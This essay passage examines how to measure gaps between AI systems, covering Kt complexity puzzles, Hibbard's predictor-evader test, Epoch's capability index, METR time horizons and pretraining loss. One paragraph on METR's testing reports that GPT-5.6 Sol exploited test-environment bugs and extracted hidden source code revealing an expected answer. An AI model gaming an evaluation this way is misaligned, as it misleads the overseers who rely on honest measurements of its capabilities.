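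Frequent draws shrink rating gaps at the top of the scale, because rating systems commonly count a draw as half a win. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a contest between things that AI models have built, counts draws this way. If two chess engines draw 98 games out of 100 and one of them wins the other two, they are only 7 points apart. Engine tournaments avoid this by starting from positions that favour one side. If the better engine scores 60 out of 100 from such positions, its lead is 70 points. Lewis wonders whether these tournaments capture a further part of chess ability or are no longer really chess, since engines this good would never reach those positions themselves.

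Some games are too simple to measure a gap. A careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses perfect play as a reference point for the board game Hex. The program MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, so the paper sets perfect play at zero and rates every other player by how far below that it falls. This measures how much a player could still improve at Hex, but a machine rated zero might exceed humans by any amount in other respects.

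### Grading problems by search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a general way to search for the solution to a problem whose answers are easy to check. The search runs all possible programs, giving more time to shorter ones, until one of them produces a solution. If a program ℓ bits long does so in τ steps, the search needs at most about 2^ℓ × τ steps, because there are 2^ℓ possible programs of that length. The base-2 logarithm of this number, for the program that makes it smallest, is Levin's *Kt complexity*:

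Kt = minimum over programs p of [ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)].

For example, if a 20-bit program solves a problem in 1,024 steps and no other program does better, Kt is 20 + 10 = 30, and the search takes up to about a billion steps. If the program were one bit longer or took twice as many steps, Kt would be 31 and the limit would be about two billion steps.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses Kt to grade puzzles in which the solver has to continue a sequence. Each puzzle should have only one reasonable answer. The sequence a, b, b, c, c doesn't meet this requirement, because two about equally simple rules continue it differently. The rule "the nth letter n times" gives c next, while "one a, then each later letter twice" gives d.

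An earlier version of the test, from 1998, used programs for a very simple computer. The new version uses a language model as the *reference machine*, and its programs are hints in ordinary English. A hint's length in bits measures how improbable its wording is under the model, so a phrase with a probability of one in a thousand is about 10 bits long. Running time is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model writes to reach the answer.

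One puzzle alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. Its first 13 terms include only four of the five tastes. The main reference machine, a 14-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-14B, couldn't continue the sequence without a hint. Given "basic tastes", it still failed, because it went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. Given "5 basic tastes", it included umami and got the sequence right. That second hint accounts for 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens the model wrote add 10.2, so the puzzle's Kt is about 42 bits.

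The reference machine only has to follow a hint, not find it, so a weak model can grade puzzles that much stronger models fail, before anyone has solved them. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 puzzles, and 51 passed all the checks with Qwen3-14B. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 to twelve language models, three times each, and counted an answer as correct only if it got all of the next five terms right.

Models tended to fail the puzzles that are hard according to the theory. The rank correlation between a puzzle's Kt and the models' success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. Leaving out running time barely changed the correlation (−0.78), so in practice a puzzle's difficulty rating on this test reflects how much of a hint the puzzle requires.

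A model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results predicts that it solves half the puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches about 87 bits, Gemini 3.8 Flash 143, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, about 160. GPT-5.6 Sol's curve falls below a one-third success rate at 190 bits, and the hardest puzzle is at 380. That leaves a range of about 190 bits for measuring more able models, but only ten puzzles fall within it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the 190-bit starting point is uncertain.

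### What a gap in bits means

If each bit doubles the search, the 56-bit gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash corresponds to about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as much search. Both models had the same limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, so Gemini can't have done that much more work. Its search must have been better directed. The bits describe the search that a solver guided by Qwen3-14B's predictions might need, and they give only an upper limit, because an untried hint may take fewer bits.

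The choice between differences and ratios matters here too. Systems with abilities of 50, 100 and 150 bits are equally spaced in bits, but when the gaps are measured as differences in search steps, the second is about 10¹⁵ times the first.

Hernández-Orallo describes ability in bits as a ratio scale and checks this by changing the reference machine. If he is right, abilities measured with one machine should be a fixed multiple of those measured with another. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference, the twelve models' abilities were about 1.46 times as large as with Qwen3-14B. With Phi-4-reasoning, from another model family, they were about the same as with Qwen3-14B. In each comparison, the line relating the two sets of abilities passed close to the origin. Two very weak models with abilities near zero help determine these lines, and without them the result still holds but is less certain.

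This is some evidence that the scale has a meaningful zero, but it doesn't show that the units are equal. If every ability under one machine is 1.46 times the ability under another, every squared ability is 2.13 times as large, so squared bits would also differ by a constant factor. But squaring turns the equal steps between 50, 100 and 150 into unequal steps of 7,500 and 12,500. The factor of 1.46 also makes it hard to take the amounts of search literally. A gap of 10 bits with Qwen3-14B is about 14.6 bits with Qwen3-8B, so the same gap means a thousandfold increase in search on the first machine and a 25,000-fold increase on the second.

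The choice of machine can matter far more for individual puzzles. One puzzle is graded 12 bits with Qwen3-14B and 103 with Phi-4-reasoning, while another is graded 97 and 12. When Hernández-Orallo tested these two machines on the 28 puzzles that both had accepted, each machine's grades predicted its successes better than the other's did, though only slightly for Phi-4-reasoning. The ranking of the twelve tested models changed much less between machines, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99.

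The test also covers only one kind of problem, sequences of text in English. The puzzles draw mostly on Western culture, so a person who had never heard of Michelin stars would do badly mostly because they lacked cultural knowledge, rather than because they reasoned poorly. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to tasks such as small games, where running time might matter more.

### Gaps too large for ordinary numbers

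Levin's measure gives every solvable puzzle a finite difficulty. In 2011 Bill Hibbard proposed a test whose levels of difficulty may not fit on an ordinary number line. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) describes it as a game between two programs, a *predictor* and an *evader*. In each round both choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and each then receives the other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. The predictor *learns* the evader if it matches every choice from some round onwards.

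The test grades a predictor by the evaders it can learn, based on how fast their running times grow over the rounds of a game. After n rounds, one evader might need n² steps to choose its next digit and another might need 2ⁿ. One function *outgrows* another if it is larger for every n beyond some point. Suppose a predictor learns every evader whose running time a function f outgrows. The predictor's level is the fastest-growing f for which this is true.

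A predictor can reach any computable level f by brute force. After n rounds, it takes the first n programs from a list of all programs and runs each for up to f(n) steps. It then copies the next choice of the first program that fits everything the evader has done so far. Each wrong program can cause only one mistake, because that mistake rules it out. Once the evader's own program is among the first n, only the finitely many programs ahead of it can still cause mistakes. The test therefore seems partly to measure computing time, since the same method reaches a higher level by running longer.

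Hibbard originally scored predictors against a numbered list of functions, each at least as large as the one before. If a predictor reaches the seventh function but not the eighth, it scores 7. Alexander and Hibbard admit that a one-point lead is a poor guide to how much harder the extra evaders are. They also prove that no program can always tell which of two predictors has the higher score.

Could a better scale give each growth rate a number that reflects its size? Alexander and Hibbard prove that the real numbers can't do this for all functions. Suppose there were such a scale, with higher numbers for faster growth and no upper limit. Then there would be a function f₀ scoring above 0, a function f₁ scoring above 1, a function f₂ scoring above 2, and so on. Now define

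g(n) = f₀(n) + f₁(n) + … + fₙ(n) + 1.

This function outgrows every function in the series, so its score would have to be higher than every whole number. No real number is.

The theorem covers all functions, including ones that no program can compute. The running times of actual programs are easier to handle because one can list the programs in sequence and give each running time a number between those of the slower-growing and faster-growing ones already placed. Real numbers can therefore represent the order of the running times, though they may not be able to represent the sizes of the steps between them.

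Suppose predictor Xₖ has level nᵏ for each k ≥ 2, and predictor Y has level 2ⁿ. Y is above every Xₖ because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every fixed power of n (for example, it exceeds n¹⁰ for all n ≥ 59). Each step from Xₖ to Xₖ₊₁ multiplies the allowed running time by n, so it seems natural to count every step as one point. Y then leads X₂ by more than any finite number of points. Giving Xₖ a score of 1 − 1/k and Y a score of 1 would keep the order and make the gap finite, but each step would be worth less than the one before.

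Alexander and Hibbard suggest that intelligence in general might be like this. There could be AI systems X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another system more intelligent than all of them. Alexander and Hibbard show only that such systems aren't obviously impossible. If they are possible, Chalmers's series of steps of at least δ could continue forever without reaching some levels of intelligence.

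Other number systems allow infinite gaps. *Ordinals* continue past the whole numbers with ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1 and so on. On one ordinal scale, X₂ scores ω², X₃ scores ω³, and Y scores ω^ω. But a second scale that Alexander and Hibbard discuss, designed to cover much faster growth, gives all three a score of 1, so the infinite gaps between them disappear.

Unlike lengths, ordinals can give a different total when added in a different order. One step followed by infinitely many is still ω, while infinitely many followed by one more is ω + 1. The *hyperreal* numbers include infinite values and give the same total in any order, but they depend on an arbitrary choice that mathematicians can prove is possible but can't write down explicitly.

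A simpler objection to infinite gaps is that any real contest between minds or machines ends after finitely many rounds, so its results could never show that a gap was infinite. Growth rates describe what happens if a game goes on forever and the players have unlimited time and memory. At round 30, for example, a predictor allowed n¹⁰ steps can take about 590 trillion, while one allowed 2ⁿ steps can take only about a billion. The second has the infinitely higher level, but its step limit doesn't overtake the first's until round 59.

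## Capability indexes and time horizons for successive AI models

Most comparisons between successive AI models start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking them. Benchmark scores are hard to interpret as measures of ability, partly because every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling. On a test with five options per question, random guessing earns 20%, so two models near that score could differ a lot in ability and still score about the same. Near the top, a few questions with wrong answer keys can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A rise from 20% to 40% therefore doesn't mean that ability has doubled, and scores that level off at 95% may mean only that the test has too few hard questions.

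Models now go from very low to near-perfect scores so quickly that no single benchmark covers more than a short stretch of AI history. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody had built a test both easy enough to register GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes complex programs. Measuring the gap between two such models requires linking easy tests to hard ones. The two best-known attempts are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which infers each test's difficulty from models' scores, and the time horizon, which measures difficulty by how long tasks take people.

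### Placing models and benchmarks on one line

The research group Epoch AI gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. The slope α belongs to the benchmark and determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit below the benchmark scores 27% and a model two units above it scores 88%. Read backwards, scores of 27%, 50% and 88% put three models at −1, 0 and +2, so the second step is twice the first. (In percentage points, it is only 1.65 times the first.)

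The same reasoning can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model B scores 95% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. These scores place B about three units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark must be four units harder. If model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark and model C scores 50% on the hard one, C is four units above A. Epoch fits all the known scores at once, estimating the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that match them best. By Lewis's count, the index covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, and most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks.

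The index's zero and unit are conventions. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by ten and dividing the slopes by ten. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, whereas an earlier version of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7. The index is therefore at most an interval scale, and it is one only if the rest of the model is right.

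The gaps can still be very uncertain. In Epoch's scores up to December 2025, GPT-3.5 has 118.6, GPT-4 has 125.8 and GPT-5 has 150, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is more than three times the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But the error range for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7. A score at the bottom of that range would put GPT-4 below GPT-3.5's central score, and a score at the top would make the two steps nearly equal.

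People still treat index points as equal units. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), OpenAI estimates its own progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, while Epoch estimates the field's progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year. Calling OpenAI's pace faster assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as large a gain in capability as a point lower down.

### From human working time to a success curve

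METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their capability in a familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first times skilled people as they attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, according to the review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Failed attempts are excluded, which could make hard tasks look shorter than they are if slower people are more likely to give up.

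Next, the models attempt the same tasks. For each of them METR fits a logistic curve relating success to task length, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve is

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. If the horizon is one hour and β, the slope, is 1, the model completes 88% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on 23-minute tasks. These figures don't describe how long the model itself works, and it might finish an "eight-hour" task in ten minutes.

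The original study combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set consisted of 66 single steps in software work that take people between one and thirty seconds, and tasks in the hardest set took experts up to eight hours. On these tasks, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times at the earlier rate. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

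The length of the time horizon is much less certain than the direction of its trend. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Opus 4.6 failed too few of the tasks to show where its limit was, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the test suite nearly saturated. Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

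Cheating also makes time horizons uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

### The curve that supplies the units

A scale in hours has a true zero and equal units, and index points come from a model that treats them as equal. Lewis argues that neither scale measures *capability* in equal units.

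His first argument concerns the logistic curve in Epoch's formula. Benchmarks give only percentages, and the curve turns these into distances. Epoch also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two versions fitted the data about equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. But they imply different distances. Going from 88% to 98% is almost as large a step as going from 50% to 88% on the logistic curve, and about a quarter as large on the straight line.

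Lewis considers the choice between these curves a fairly minor problem. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so other reasonable curves would give much the same broad picture. He is more troubled by the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only by being shifted or stretched. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way.

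Without that assumption, the index would have no fixed unit and would again be only a ranking. If each benchmark could have any rising curve, one could stretch the top of the capability scale by any amount and stretch the curves of the hard benchmarks to match without changing any predicted score. The scores would therefore fit any order-preserving rescaling of capability equally well.

Someone who wants firmer units could instead use only benchmarks with equal slopes. One unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every benchmark, just as a 400-point Elo lead means the same odds against every opponent. The real index doesn't require equal slopes, so one unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 2. Even with equal slopes, the index would measure only the odds of answering benchmark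 questions correctly. Lewis compares this to a mathematics test on which one person gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4. Their odds of success differ by a factor of 2.25, but hardly anyone would say that the first person is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

### Tests built around current models

Benchmark designers choose questions that separate current models, because a test that every model passes or every model fails is useless for comparing them. Lewis argues that this makes the scale depend on the models it measures. Suppose AI progress is slowing down, while each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last. A smaller improvement would then take a model from the bottom of a new test to the top, so progress could look steady. Benchmarks that cover increasingly wide ranges could hide an acceleration in the same way.

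Epoch's formula can distinguish these cases because a narrow benchmark has a steep slope, which the fit accounts for, but only on the assumption that all the curves share a shape. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical correction that pulls the slopes towards zero. He calls this far from conclusive, since the fit may be handling the steeper slopes correctly.

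The mix of subjects in an index changes too. If designers add many hard programming tests, a model that is especially good at programming will rise on the index, partly because its measure of "general capability" has shifted toward programming. Researchers also disagree about whether one dimension is enough. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, separate analyses of language models' scores have found one, two and three underlying factors.

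An early version of Epoch's index made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the later step less impressive. Epoch suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step seem smaller, or that sparse data had made the older scores unreliable. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the index's distances come from modelling assumptions and needn't match anyone's idea of a big step. Such disputes are hard to settle because there is no third measure that both sides accept as correct.

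### Was Opus 4.6 a bigger step than everything before it?

METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Lewis separately argues that if capability rises in proportion to the time horizon, the 426-minute gain between the two models would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which amounts to 293 minutes.

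Using the 80% horizon makes the comparison less extreme, but the update is still 40% as large as everything before it. The problem isn't specific to these two models, because any quantity that doubles every six months grows more in the latest seven months than in all the time before. Adding a constant to the horizon doesn't help, since it leaves the differences unchanged.

The oddity disappears on a logarithmic scale. Opus 4.5's horizon is about 14 doublings above a one-second task, and Opus 4.6's is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5's. Lewis suggests that a logarithm might suit human working times because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a more able person needs some constant fraction of the time a less able person needs. He might answer a question from a mathematics student's qualifying exam after weeks of studying the textbooks, while the student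 would need far less time. It doesn't seem to follow that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics.

If he is right, tasks don't have fixed lengths. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its outside testers at maintenance tasks from METR's codebase. If METR had timed only people like its engineers, every horizon might have been far shorter. The doubling time would have been about the same, since dividing all the horizons by ten doesn't change how often they double.

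One could argue that time is the right measure of ability and that our intuitions about ability are compressed, as our sense of loudness is. Lewis concedes that the numbers are consistent with either view, but he thinks this one gives up the time horizon's main attraction, which was that people found it intuitive. It also requires saying that a child who progresses from times tables to a doctorate has improved by many orders of magnitude, and that a machine could be a thousand times better than an expert and still be unable to do what the best people do. He asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity.

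The choice of scale can change which of two steps between models is larger. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates time horizons for ten models from a separate machine-learning benchmark. Nine of them also have scores on Epoch's index, and the table compares three of those.

| Scale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | GPT-5 | First step | Second step | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, points | 130.0 | 135.2 | 150.0 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 2.8 |
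| WeirdML horizon, hours | 1.9 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| WeirdML horizon, doublings above one hour | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The last two rows contain the same measurements, but the second step is nearly twice as large as the first in one row and smaller than the first in the other. The first and last rows also disagree, although Lewis treats the index as roughly the logarithm of the horizon. This second disagreement may just be noise, because the error range for o1-preview runs from 4.2 to 10.5 hours, and at 4.2 hours the second step would be larger in doublings too.

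### From test tasks to real work

Even a scale with perfect units could measure the wrong thing. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* recounts METR's own list of ways in which its original tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer can mark every task, which rules out most open-ended problems. No task involves coordinating or competing with others, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few carry a penalty for a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

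METR's November tests went somewhat beyond this, and the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeed at real research tasks done inside the company. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is growing.

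One can check this roughly by fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups. This gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, but the horizon doubles about every five months, fairly close to the pace on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Success fell more gradually with task length in October than in March, so the agents gained more on hard tasks than the curve implies they gained on easy ones.

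The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend a curve far below the shortest tasks used to fit it. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. Still, the calculation shows how Naam can find slow growth in the same kind of data where someone else finds a doubling every five months, because they require different levels of reliability. Success also varied by type of work. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models.

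Lewis thinks money may be the least bad summary. The amount customers pay for an upgrade measures what it is worth to them, not how much more capable it is, and a dollar of value needs no explanation. But the amount also depends on prices, products and how quickly people change their habits, so a large step in ability could earn little at first.

### What the scales can still do

Most people who build these measures seem to regard their units as only conventions. A commenter on Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, says that basically everyone who works on the metrics agrees with Lewis. They defend the measures by arguing that a scale can be useful without equal units.

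A capability index can rank models whose scores are far apart. The order of GPT-4 and GPT-5 doesn't depend on the logistic curve, and GPT-5's score is far above the top of GPT-4's error range. The order is less certain when scores are close. Epoch puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, but their error ranges mostly overlap, and GPT-5.2 ranks higher by WeirdML time horizon.

Another reader points out that temperature, Lewis's example of a successful scale, also involves a choice, since one could argue that the step from 10 to 100 kelvins equals the step from 100 to 1,000. The reader says engineers handle this by listing the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, then testing whether those quantities predict the outcomes. By that standard, a capability scale is good if it predicts well, whether or not its units are equal in some deeper sense.

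Time horizons have done reasonably well by that standard. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. Continuing the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours for the end of the year. The forecaster chose 24 hours, with 15 and 40 as the 20th and 80th percentiles. A month later, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, the forecaster thought this was too low. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The tasks had changed by then, so the comparison isn't exact, but the original forecast was good. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't slowed by November 2026.

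An accurate forecast of the time horizon is not in itself a forecast of anything else. It also gives no reason to measure progress in hours rather than doublings, because "the horizon will go from 5 hours to 20" and "the horizon will double twice" are the same prediction. Forecasting therefore supports using the scale to say *when* a model will reach some level. This doesn't require equal units of ability, just as counting the years between levels in the history of chess programs doesn't.

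A scale can also provide more information than a ranking without being a true interval scale, as with Mohs's minerals. Lewis admits that capability is closer to linear in the Epoch index than in the index raised to the 250th power, but he replies that a scale has to do much more than beat an absurd alternative before anyone can trust its intervals. His reply is fair if we want to know whether progress is speeding up by 20%. But we can say that one step is larger than another if it is larger on every plausible curve that fits the data. In the middle of the scale, where many benchmarks overlap and the same tests cover both steps, a step of 20 index points is probably larger than a step of one point.

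### Do the index and the horizon confirm each other?

The logarithm of the time horizon correlates well with the Epoch index. If the methods behind them were unrelated, this correlation would be good evidence that both measure something real, and perhaps that the logarithm of time and the index share a natural unit. The evidence is weaker the more the methods have in common.

METR's and Epoch's curves are closely related in form. Replacing log₂ h with C and log₂ t with D turns METR's curve into Epoch's. The main differences are that METR gets difficulty from timing people instead of inferring it from scores, and fits a slope to each model instead of each benchmark. Timing people is a substantive difference because models' success could have had little to do with how long tasks take people, but METR found that the two are related.

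The logarithm, however, comes partly from how the test is built. METR's tasks take from seconds to hours, and their lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A model that passes a further 6% of the tasks therefore roughly doubles its time horizon, whatever its score was before. Lewis shows that counting the tasks a model completes, then exponentiating, gives nearly the same results as METR's method. The straight line on METR's logarithmic chart and the fairly straight line on Epoch's may both reflect little more than a steady rise in the share of test items that models get right.

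The two measures may also share a flaw. Both join older, simpler tests to newer ones that require many steps, which magnify small differences in ability. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes it 61% of the time. So when models move from the simple tests to the long ones, the same improvement in ability raises their scores more. Lewis thinks this could explain at least part of the speed-up that both measures show in 2024. Companies also began training models to reason step by step that year, and designers began building tests of reasoning.

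Opus 4.6 failed some of the very short tasks in METR's data. Changing all of those failures to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A model that did better on easy tasks would get a lower rating, which suggests that no single curve fits both the short tasks and the long ones.

A useful check would score each model using only benchmarks that existed before its release, so that designers couldn't have fitted the tests to it. The WeirdML benchmark provides a partial check. Time horizons measured on it double about every 4.8 months, close to METR's recent pace, though its estimate for Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, compared with METR's 12. Epoch also looked for the 2024 speed-up in three other measures, and found it in time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks but not in WeirdML. That fits Lewis's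 explanation, since WeirdML is a single benchmark without a join. The index and the time horizon also don't always move together. Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Anthropic's Mythos model jumped on METR's chart but stayed close to trend on Epoch's index.

Agreement among these measures is therefore good evidence that models are improving quickly at tasks a computer can grade. But the measures share many of the assumptions that determine the size of each improvement, so their agreement is weak evidence about those sizes.

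## Prediction error as a measure of the step between models

Researchers can also grade a language model by how well it predicts text it hasn't seen, which doesn't require writing questions or timing people. Companies build these models in two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The result is called a *base model*, and prediction error is a measure of this model. Further training, much of it reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, then turns the base model into an assistant that can reason at length and carry out tasks.

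The usual form of it is *log-perplexity*, also called cross-entropy loss or just loss. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The four values of −ln p are 0.11, 0.69, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 0.95. *Perplexity* itself is e^L, here about 2.6, so the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.6 equally likely tokens.

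A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a token at 1/8 takes three, so dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the average number of bits per token. Loss therefore has equal units and a true zero, which no benchmark score has. But equal drops in prediction error may not be equal steps in intelligence.

### From prediction to intelligence

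Almost any ability that helps people write a text also helps in predicting it. For example, working out what a function does helps in predicting the number that a software test checks for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that prompting and later training mostly bring out abilities the base model already has. He supports this with the losses of OpenAI's models on internal code that the company had held out of their training data.

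| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Model | Abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | a later model | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | future models | new abilities that he can't yet name |

(The percentages are geometric means and assume natural logarithms.)

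Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. Loss suits this purpose partly because it can still distinguish between models after they reach the top scores on benchmarks. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of computing power misses. That matters more than many people assumed, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each in training, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's own loss data.

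The table is weaker evidence that loss measures intelligence. Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after the fact, and he says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The blogger thezvi also doubts that lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. Everything about these models was improving at once, including their later training, so one would expect a correlation over time even if loss contributed little.

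Another weakness is that averaging hides which predictions improved. In the four-token example, suppose the model doubles the probability of the hardest token from 0.1 to 0.2. The loss falls from 0.95 to 0.78. It would fall by the same amount if the hardest token stayed at 0.1 and the two middling ones rose from 0.5 to 0.71. If the hardest token is the key step of a proof and the middling ones are punctuation, most people would call only the first change a gain in intelligence. Such differences may average out over a large codebase, but not necessarily in the same way for every pair of models.

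A model can have a low loss and still be inaccurate, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS. People make mistakes when they write, and a model lowers its loss by predicting those mistakes too.

### A sevenfold acceleration

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. They did this two days after OpenAI published the data. In their fit, loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's latest internal model, which the company hasn't released.

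The multiple of seven depends on where the first line starts. As thezvi observes, base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so much of the early decline comes from the single drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the line started at GPT-4, the earlier pace would be slower and the multiple larger.

In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation of why base models stalled and then improved so quickly that requires no change in the underlying pace of research. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Once it solved its pretraining problems, the accumulated improvements and unused computing power all took effect within a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that came out around March 2026 as two years of research coming to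 fruition at once. The steeper line falls by about 0.12 over nine months. Averaged over those nine months and the two stalled years, the fall is about 0.04 a year.

Earlier reporting fits this account. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cited Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less computing power in pretraining than its predecessor, partly because companies were short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve models. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to AI automating the work. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. gw treats the backlog as the default explanation, without claiming to know that it is right.

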